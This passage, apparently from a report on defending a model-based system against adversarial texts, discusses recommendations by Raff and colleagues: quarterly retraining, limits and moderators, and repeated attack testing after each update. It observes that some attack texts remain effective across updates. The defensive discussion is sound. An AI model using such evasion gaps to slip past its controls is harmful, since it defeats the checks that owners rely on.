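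Raff and colleagues also recommend regular retraining, because a text that fools the current model may fail against the next one. Quarterly retraining would still leave an attacker up to three months to reuse a successful text, and some texts will still work after the update. Raff and colleagues support these controls with arguments and case studies but don't measure how many attacks each one stops. An owner can measure this by running the attack test against the whole system, with its limits and moderators in place, and repeating it after each update.
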